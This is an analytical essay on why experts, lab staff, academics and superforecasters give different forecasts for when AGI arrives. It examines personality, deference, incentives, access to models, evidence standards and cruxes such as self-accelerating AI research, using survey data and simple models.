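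Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. Worry about AI could equally lead people to read about safety. A few safety researchers may also account for much of the link between familiarity and scepticism. Their average ratings for the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They rated the claim that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If those seven were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, they alone could produce a correlation of roughly −0.17.

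None of these results concerns when AGI *will* arrive. Field refers to experts' "AGI timelines", but he asked when people *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". A researcher could want AGI as soon as possible but not expect it until 2080.

The statement closest to a question about timing was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Academics gave it an average rating of 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers may therefore expect AGI sooner, but the statement combines a date with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may disagree with the statement because they think preparation will take 30 years. In the 2019 survey, which collected actual dates, there was no sign that people familiar with AI safety gave earlier ones.

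### Thinking style and personality

People with an actively open-minded thinking style look for information that contradicts their beliefs and change their minds when they find it, as PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* explains. This style gives them no obvious reason to forecast early or late dates, but they should revise their forecasts more when strong new evidence appears, which would make those forecasts less stable over time. Testing this requires asking each person for a forecast at least twice.

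Field's readings are a weak test of psychological explanations. Few people changed their views afterwards, which he takes as a sign of robust worldviews, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read gives even an open-minded expert little reason to change. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 for each passage, and a comparison of two groups that small will usually miss any difference below about 0.85 standard deviations.

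Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An open person might take the strange idea of imminent AGI more seriously and so forecast an earlier date. A person high in neuroticism might see more danger in AI but would not necessarily expect AGI sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration offers only hints about personality. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the full report guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. The institute measured neither trait, and people who become superforecasters have already shown that they will put long hours into forecasting.

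No published study seems to have given AI researchers a test of personality or thinking style and also asked them for a dated forecast. The closest is a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. About 125 AI alignment researchers took a Big Five personality test, rated how optimistic they are in general, and rated their agreement with a statement that AGI would arrive within five years. Their traits predicted their opinions on alignment questions better than chance, but AE Studio reports no result linking traits to agreement with the AGI statement.

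The company released the data, so anyone could check. The answer would be crude, because a researcher who expects AGI in six years and one who expects it in sixty would both disagree with the statement. A sample of 125 is also usually too small to detect a correlation below about 0.25.

Effects in this area may well be smaller than that. In *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, Sulik, Rim and colleagues surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and related fields on 16 controversies, such as whether personality is stable across life. Researchers' cognitive traits were associated with their positions, even among people who studied similar topics with similar methods. Tolerance of ambiguity was linked to the widest range of controversies. Its coefficient for the view that people act from rational self-interest was −0.181, which would account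 for about 3% of the variance if both measures are in standard deviations. None of the survey questions were about the future.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test psychological explanations directly by measuring traits first, preferably weeks before the forecasts, so that thinking about AI does not affect how people describe themselves. They would then ask everyone for dates on several AI questions in the same format, and repeat the questions at least once, perhaps a year later. Including a few forecasts unrelated to AI would help to separate general optimism from beliefs about AI. Comparing people within the same community would prevent a difference between, say, superforecasters and academics from being mistaken for a difference in personality.

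Asking each person for several forecasts also reduces the number of people required. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and a tendency to give early dates is 0.2, and the trait scale has a reliability of 0.8. If a single forecast has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.13, and detecting it will take about 490 people. If averaging several forecasts raises their reliability to 0.8, about 300 people will be enough. Testing all five traits, with a correction for the extra comparisons, would then take about 450. LEAP's 339 experts would therefore be enough to test one trait chosen in advance, but not all five.

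A correlation of 0.2 between a trait and forecast dates would explain only 4% of the variance in dates. Given the spread of HLMI answers in 2023, if someone one standard deviation below average on the trait forecast a 20-year wait, someone one standard deviation above average would typically forecast about 29 years. To explain a lasting difference, the trait would have to predict the second round of forecasts about as well as the first.

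## Testing social explanations

Colleagues may also give similar dates for social reasons, whatever their personalities. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to take jobs at AI labs (*selection*). Newcomers may learn from their colleagues or defer to them (*influence*). Investors, employers and reviewers may reward some answers more than others (*incentives*). People inside a lab also see models before the public does (*access*).

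Lab staff might forecast earlier dates than academics because researchers who already expect early dates leave academia for the labs, because labs answer to investors while academics answer to reviewers, or because lab staff are closer to new capabilities. Each explanation predicts the same gap between the two groups, so finding that gap doesn't show which of them is at work. The interviews by Field and colleagues, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than lab staff, therefore give some support to all of them.

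Following people into and out of a lab would separate the four explanations.

| Explanation | On joining | After some years inside | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already earlier than outsiders | Same gap as on joining | Still earlier |
| Influence | Same as outsiders | Has drifted towards colleagues' dates | Drifts back slowly, if at all |
| Incentives | Public answers turn earlier, private ones do not | Public and private answers still differ | Public answers return to the private ones |
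| Access | Turns earlier on seeing unreleased models | Stays ahead of outsiders | Outsiders catch up as the models come out |

Everyone's forecasts may change in the meantime, so the study would also have to question outsiders on the same dates. The best comparison group would be people who turned down an offer from the same lab, since they probably held similar views beforehand. Forecasts from former staff are harder to interpret, because they may still own shares in the company or have left after changing their minds. Field and colleagues spoke to seven current and four former lab researchers, but only once each.

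### Who joins, and who persuades whom

An early sign of selection comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. One of its four groups was made up of people who attended conferences on AGI, at a time when most AI research was about narrow tasks. Their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other groups. Toby Walsh later wrote in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect AGI early.

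The AGI group gave an earlier median date than the other groups for a 90% chance of human-level AI, but not for a 10% chance. Its median year for a 90% chance was 2065, while the other groups' medians ranged from 2070 to 2093. For a 10% chance, its median was 2022, in the middle of the other groups' range of 2020 to 2024.

These figures are consistent with both selection and influence, because people who go to the same conferences talk to each other. If influence were responsible, regular attendees should give earlier dates than first-time attendees.

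A similar dispute arose over *Survey of AI safety*, which was conducted at an event on existential risk and polled leaders in AI safety about priorities. Critics wrote that the organisers had selected people with similar beliefs and put memos promoting one of the priorities on the reading list. An organiser conceded that the first point was fair and that some people had read the memos before answering, but doubted that the memos had much influence. Running the survey before sending out the reading list would have removed this uncertainty.

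Selection also affects who answers a survey. Epoch AI reports that half of the people who volunteered forecasts of AI progress in 2025 expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Those dates are common among people who work on AI safety, but much earlier than ESPAI's median of 2047.

*Deference on AI timelines* gives more direct evidence of influence. It reports that in October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, named the people they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast in 2020. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the next most common answers, which were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

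The survey probably understates deference. People with views of their own may have been keener to take part, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they had no independent view. One commenter suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to. Another user, commenting on *Deference on AI timelines*, said their own view was "very largely affected" by Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years, even when it felt independent.

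People can also adopt a view by adopting someone else's arguments for it. In the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one reader argued that technical reasons are often a form of testimony, because the arguments that reach a person have already been filtered. The post's author replied that accepting an argument because it is convincing does not count as deference. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it matters little when counting independent opinions. If 50 people accept the same flawed argument, they will all be wrong in the same direction, whether or not they checked it.

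Deferring to others can produce accurate forecasts. Another reader of the same post recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI was about to reach a certain capability. They said they had heard it from smart people they trusted. Some of those people had heard it from others, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The capability arrived about a year later, so the forecasts were right, but they were not independent, because they came mostly from one person with inside access.

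### How deference reduces the number of opinions

Suppose ten researchers each give a date for HLMI, but only three of them, A, B and C, have worked one out. Four of the others repeat A's date, and three repeat B's.

| Source of the date | People who give it | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 |

If the three sources make independent errors of similar size, the average of the ten dates is as reliable as the average of

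1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.4

independent forecasts. The answer is less than three because the average gives A's date five times as much weight as C's.

If one person's forecast is typically off by 15 years, the average of ten independent forecasts would be off by about 5 years, but the average of these ten will be off by about 10 because they are not independent. Anyone who treats them as independent will expect their average to be about twice as accurate as it is.

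Most people don't copy a date outright, but adjust their own towards other people's. Their errors are then partly correlated. If *n* people's errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of forecasts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If forecasts within a community have a correlation of 0.4, ten of them carry as much information as 2.2 independent forecasts, and a hundred carry only as much as 2.5. Asking a few people outside the community could therefore help much more than asking more people inside it.

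Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they don't defer to one another. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, and that single teams or individuals usually build the influential forecasting models, with little independent checking. The 2022 forum survey treated Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions. Averaging their forecasts therefore provides less information than averaging three independent ones.

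Deference also leads people to count the same evidence twice. One reader of the post on deference cited a rule for combining opinions, under which people who start with no evidence either way multiply their own odds by the other person's. If two researchers independently reach odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that HLMI will arrive by 2040, each should move to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both took their 80% from Cotra, they have learned nothing from each other and should stay at 80%. When people in a community state dates without their sources, they cannot tell whether their forecasts are independent.

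The same reader proposed an experiment in which researchers would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and ask again. The second probability would come from an expert, a layperson or a member of the same community. Comparing how far people moved in each case would show whether they were responding to evidence or to group membership.

If the members of a community all defer to one forecaster, their forecasts will look like a stable community difference until that person's date changes, and then they will all move at once. Researchers who repeat a survey should therefore ask respondents whose forecasts they rely on, and check whether respondents' dates change soon after those forecasters' dates do.

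### What researchers think their peers believe

Pressure to conform depends on what people think their colleagues believe, which may be wrong. In the 2023 ESPAI, nine in ten of those asked thought they disagreed only moderately or "not much" with the typical researcher about when HLMI will arrive. Yet the spread of the fixed-probabilities answers implies that nearly half of respondents gave a wait more than double or less than half the median. Many researchers may not realise how far they are from the median, or they may not consider the difference between 10 and 20 years a large disagreement. Respondents were not asked to estimate the typical researcher's forecast.

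Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The experts estimated the chance that a digital mind (a computer system capable of subjective experience) would exist by 2040. They also guessed the median answer in their own field, and earned more for accurate guesses.

| Group | Number of people | Actual median | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
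| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

The AI research and policy experts underestimated their group by 18 percentage points (*p* = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest several possible reasons. Social or professional pressure may keep people from voicing early dates, making those dates seem rarer than they are. The survey may have attracted people with early dates, and participants may not have allowed for this. Participants may also have thought they had special insight, or that their peers were too conservative.

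Some people feel social pressure to understate their forecasts. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that the chances they gave in conversation for transformative AI within ten years were uncharacteristically low. The same person had worried that giving their true probabilities in a 2020 survey would make the community look weird, but gave them anyway. If understating forecasts in conversation is common, anonymous surveys should produce earlier dates than conversations or signed statements do.

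However, a biased sample seems to explain the 18-point gap better. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, surveyed a larger and more representative group of AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and those asked when the chance would reach 50% gave 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 34% for 2040, close to the 32% that the experts in the smaller survey guessed. Those experts may have judged their field correctly and misjudged only who had answered the survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different definitions and the line joins answers to two question formats.

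The guesses may also reflect little knowledge of any particular group. Four of the five average guesses lie between 30% and 33%, although the actual medians range from 15% to 50%. The forecasters' guess was twice their group's actual figure, and pressure against early dates cannot explain an overestimate.

Question format affects guesses about peers too. When Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked about the chance by 2034, the median guess for AI researchers was 50%, twice the true figure. When they asked for a year, the median guess was 2050, which was correct. The median guess for the public's probability by 2034 was also 50%, so many respondents may have used "fifty-fifty" to mean they didn't know.

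AI safety researchers made the opposite error from the one in *Futures with Digital Minds*. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's personality survey did not expect AGI within five years, but thought that their community did. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, so they were not simply out of touch. Perhaps the colleagues who expect AGI soonest talk about their forecasts the most. Here, too, the sample may explain the result, because AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, and people who expect AGI later may have been more likely to respond.

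Both of the smaller surveys asked either a related question or about a single cut-off. A survey would give better evidence if it asked a random sample of researchers for their own median year for AGI and, in the same format, for their guess of the sample's median.

### Company leaders: what they gain and what they know

The leaders of AI companies have a reason to forecast early dates. Investors are more likely to pay for huge data centres if they think AGI is a few years away, and talented researchers are more likely to join. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that labs would release their best models rather than keep them secret because they "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. Raising that money would be harder for a chief executive who said AGI was 40 years away.

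This shows that leaders have a motive, but not that they are insincere. Someone who did not expect AGI soon would be unlikely to found a company to build it, so selection alone could explain why leaders sincerely give early dates. A motive also doesn't make a forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the development they predict. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation and became a target that the chip industry planned around.

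Defenders of the leaders reply that the leaders know the most about coming systems. OpenAI, for example, spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it. Secrecy may be growing, since 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

ESPAI's results allow a rough estimate of how much early access to models could shift forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. If lab staff react to new models as other researchers do when they see them later, a six-month lead at that pace would put their dates five or six years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022 the median moved by only one year, so the same lead would have made almost no difference. Access could therefore explain a gap of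 several years during rapid progress, but explaining a gap of decades would require a much longer lead or much more surprising models.

People who work closely with a system can also misjudge it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be *more* uncertain about it than people one step removed. If so, insiders speaking only from what they know should give wide ranges. A leader who names one confident date does not fit that pattern, although interviews rarely leave room for a full probability curve.

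Surveying employees privately within a single company could help show whether their forecasts reflect financial incentives or knowledge of unreleased models. Labs often limit their newest models to certain teams, while employees on other teams own the same kind of shares. If only the teams with access give earlier dates, access is the likely cause. If everyone gives early dates in public but later ones in an anonymous survey that pays for accuracy, the likely cause is incentives. The Forecasting Research Institute found small differences between professions, but this does not rule out either effect at the few companies building the most advanced models.

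Academics also have an incentive to be cautious, because a professor who predicts AGI within three years risks looking foolish to reviewers and colleagues. Saying that the question needs more research carries very little risk. Part of the gap between labs and universities could therefore come from academics giving later dates than they believe.

### What a community accepts as evidence

Communities can also differ because their rules about evidence differ. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about where a defendant was even though they may be informative. Science likewise gives little weight to speculative arguments and waits for results that can persuade people whatever they believed before. Its conclusions are more solid as a result, but it reaches them later than some individuals do. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in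 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about 80 years later.

She thinks AI is moving too fast for this process. By the time METR began to study the AI tools of late 2025, its experiment no longer worked. Programmers were dropping out or changing which tasks they submitted because they did not want to risk having to work without AI. A researcher who relied on METR's published trial would already have had an outdated picture of AI.

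Cotra is writing about agreement on AI's risks, but her account also implies that academics who wait for established results should forecast later dates than people who extrapolate, and should move towards the extrapolators' dates as results come in. The gap would then be a delay rather than a permanent difference in outlook. Researchers could test this by asking the same academics what date the published evidence supports and what date they would bet on. Under Cotra's account, the second date should be earlier. If the two dates are the same, academics are not merely holding back a view they privately accept.

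She does not want to abandon the rules. She expects that basing policy less strictly on science would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to careful regulation of AI. She also thinks agreement could come faster than it did on climate change, because with each new model researchers can test more and see whose predictions were right.

The comparison with Arrhenius favours early forecasters, because people remember the speculative arguments that proved correct and forget most of the others. Strict rules about evidence delayed agreement on his estimate, but they also kept many false ideas from being accepted. A community's slowness to accept early AGI dates is therefore no evidence that the dates are right. The delay may also be small across the field, because academics and industry researchers gave similar dates in the 2019 survey, though AI was changing more slowly then.

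## Testing whether arguments and evidence explain the differences

Two people can give very different dates because they hold different models of how AI improves, even if they have similar temperaments and colleagues. One researcher may expect AI systems to soon do AI research and speed up their own development, while another expects computing power or data to run short first. If this explains the differences, they should last only as long as the evidence is unclear.

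If that is right, people who disagree about dates should move towards each other once the right factual question is settled, though they may not do so at once, even if they reason perfectly. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI research will become self-accelerating, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so both multiply their odds by four. Their probabilities rise to 31% and 80%, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 49. A second result of the same strength raises them to 64% and 94%, and the gap shrinks to 30 points. So a wider gap just after new evidence appears doesn't show that anyone is ignoring the evidence.

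### Whether AI research speeds itself up

In Patel's (2026) podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil says he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project differ mainly in how strongly they believe in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data. Each improvement makes them better at finding the next, so years of progress happen in months.

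In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, breaks the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop accelerates only if enough of the gain carries through all three stages.

A simplified sum shows why people can disagree so much about the outcome. Suppose an improvement worth one year of ordinary progress leads to a further improvement worth *r* years, which leads to another worth *r*² years, and so on. If *r* is below 1, then

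total progress = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

An *r* of 0.5 gives two years of progress in total, and an *r* of 0.9 gives ten. If *r* is 1 or more, progress continues until something else stops it. Two researchers who put *r* at 0.8 and 1.1 disagree only modestly about a number nobody has measured well, but they will describe very different futures.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending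 on the benchmark analysis, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, because it is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. However, he raised his probability of an intelligence explosion only moderately. A doubling of speed from extra labour shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not yet cancel most of the benefit, but that shortage could still become serious later.

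Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, read the same evidence more sceptically. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause but, he argues, not growth in the compute used for experiments. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 31% of a doubling in pace, more than the 20% that METR left for everything other than AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If he is right, Davidson's second stage is also less certain, because labour and compute grew together.

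Tadepalli also doubts staff reports of how much AI helps them. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

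### Whether gains on benchmarks carry over to other work

Someone can accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still give a late date for AGI. Tadepalli says the real crux is the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step. People with long timelines often expect it to require data from other fields that automated researchers cannot easily collect.

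AI companies train many of their systems by rewarding correct answers, so these systems improve most where answers are easy to check. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that people in real jobs get conflicting feedback, and that their tasks overlap and depend on context that is hard to pass on. She also describes Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines need far less computation for reasoning than for perception and movement, which people find effortless. If benchmarks leave out the hardest skills, rising scores are weak evidence about when AI could do every job.

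The usual reply is that AI doesn't need to master those skills before it automates research. Kokotajlo told Patel that many current limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, would "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research sped up. AI research also consists largely of coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check. People's views on the first disagreement therefore partly determine their views on the second. Those who expect a strong feedback loop can treat present weaknesses as short-lived instead of asking how long each will take to fix.

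Revenue is a check that does not depend on benchmarks, since customers pay only for what they find useful. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. This is good evidence that scores and usefulness have risen together, but it covers only work that customers already buy from AI companies, so a sceptic could accept it and still expect nursing or building work to take decades to automate.

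### Whether computing power or data runs short

The third disagreement concerns the inputs to AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Soon afterwards, the cost of data centres might approach what the United States economy could sustain. A forecaster who thinks computing power drives progress will therefore put a high probability on AGI in the next few years and a lower yearly probability after that. The forecaster's cumulative probability rises steeply and then flattens, so a small change in the early probabilities can move the median by decades. If the cumulative probability reaches 48% in 2031 and then gains 1 point a year, the median is 2033, but if it reaches only 35% in 2031 and gains at the same rate, the median is 2046.

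Algorithms might make up for a shortage of chips, but some may need large-scale computing to work. In the podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. Automated researchers that can run only small experiments might never discover the next one. Davidson doubts that a shortage of data could stop an intelligence explosion.

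AI companies hold most of the data that could settle these questions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. Reasonable people outside the companies can therefore disagree for years without seeing the evidence that would resolve their disagreement. If a survey found stable differences over those years, its results would not show whether the cause was missing evidence or stable personalities.

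### How much a model can explain

If models of progress explain the differences, then changing a model's inputs should produce gaps about as large as those between people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a model simple enough to check by hand. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today and *U* the factor at which AI qualifies as an Automated Coder. If *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, then

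months to wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5, which give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months.

| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| *D* of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| *u* of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| *u* of 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |

The values of 1.2 and 1.04 come from a METR study of programmers that probably underestimated the speed-up, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The value of 3.5 comes from surveys of Anthropic staff, who probably overestimate it. Forecasts from people who trust one kind of evidence more than the other could differ by two and a half years, even if those people agree on everything else.

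The XPT allows a similar check over decades. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a model that estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Some of the tournament's questions correspond to inputs of her model. In an analysis that Hadshar reports, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced those inputs with the superforecasters' answers but kept Cotra's estimate of the computing power required.

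| Chance by | Cotra's model, her 2020 inputs | Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | Superforecasters' direct forecast of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% | 74.8% |

Changing the inputs alone brought Cotra's forecast for 2050 very close to the superforecasters' own. The match is poorer for 2100, and the two forecasts concern different events. The result also doesn't show whether the superforecasters formed their views on the inputs before their timelines. A superforecaster who already felt that AGI was far away might have given cautious answers about computing power for that reason.

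### Measuring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people's forecasts closer together. Conditional forecasts show the size of that change. Each person gives the probability of each possible answer, and then a forecast that assumes that answer is correct.

Two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2035. The proposed crux is whether, by the end of 2027, an AI will complete month-long research projects as well as top human researchers.

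| | Chance that it will | AGI by 2035 if it does | AGI by 2035 if it does not | Overall chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Each overall forecast is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Ana's, for example, is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%. The two forecasters start 40 points apart. The gap would fall to 25 points if the AI succeeds and to 15 if it fails, so learning the outcome would remove 38% or 63% of their disagreement, respectively.

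If Ben accepted Ana's 70% but kept his own conditional forecasts, his overall forecast would rise to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. So 18 points of their 40-point gap come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do by 2027, and the other 22 from disagreement about what that ability would mean for AGI. Waiting until 2027 will settle the first disagreement, but they may need other evidence to settle the second.

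A question can seem important and still be a poor crux. If two forecasters already expect the same answer, learning it will change little. The gap between their forecasts can even widen if one regards the result as decisive and the other regards it as irrelevant.

### Attempts to close the gap

The XPT tested whether argument could bring forecasts closer together. Participants worked in teams through four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, experts' probability of AGI by 2050 was still more than twice that of superforecasters. On the tournament's main subject, the risk of catastrophe, the institute concluded that neither group had changed the other's views much.

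The disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding. One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they projected forward from the impressive models of the past year or two, or took a longer view of a field with about 75 years of optimistic predictions behind it. They knew where they disagreed, but they couldn't use the facts available in 2022 to settle how much weight each approach deserved. Some teams also cited forecasts by Cotra, Kurzweil and the forecasting site Metaculus as reasons to expect AGI earlier, so their arguments relied partly on deference. By 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts. Different people took part, but four years of AI progress may have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together after four months of argument had failed to.

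The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration studied fewer people in more depth. Its sceptics and concerned participants looked for cruxes together, but they still disagreed widely about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. In results published in 2024, the institute found that answers to questions due to be resolved by 2030 would close only a small part of that gap. Disagreements about AGI dates should be easier to settle than disagreements about risk, because a person has to change their forecast when the predicted year passes without AGI, while nothing that happens by 2030 would force a similar change to a forecast about catastrophe by 2100.

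In 2025, METR ran a pilot study with the institute on a question closer to timelines. It asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. The speedup would count if effective compute, which treats better algorithms as extra computing power, grew as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

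| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

The condition closes 79% of the gap, and METR concluded that seeing whether AI could match people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But this result covers only the case in which AI succeeds. Suppose each median is one person's forecast, and both people give AI a 30% chance of success. If AI failed, the superforecaster's forecast would have to be about 4% and the expert's almost 20%, so the gap would grow to 16 points. The expert's forecast could fall much after a failure only if the expert had been nearly certain of success. Because there were so few participants, and medians need not behave like one person's forecasts, this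 calculation is a reason to ask people directly what they would forecast if AI failed.

Other conditions worked less well. Participants would have learned little from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

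The participants also forecast four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. Experts gave each a median chance above 18%, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform society, while superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. Evidence about AI research could therefore bring people's forecast dates closer without reducing their disagreement about what would follow.

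### Kokotajlo and Lifland, revision by revision

A few forecasters publish their medians together with their reasons for each change. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts up to January 2026. Both worked on *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. The scenario was never a confident prediction, and Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2031. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the group's later posts continue the record.

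In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Evidence or reasons cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Models built for *AI 2027*, including an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools slowed programmers |
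| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The same |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete; impressive new models |
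| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed-up and revenue |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

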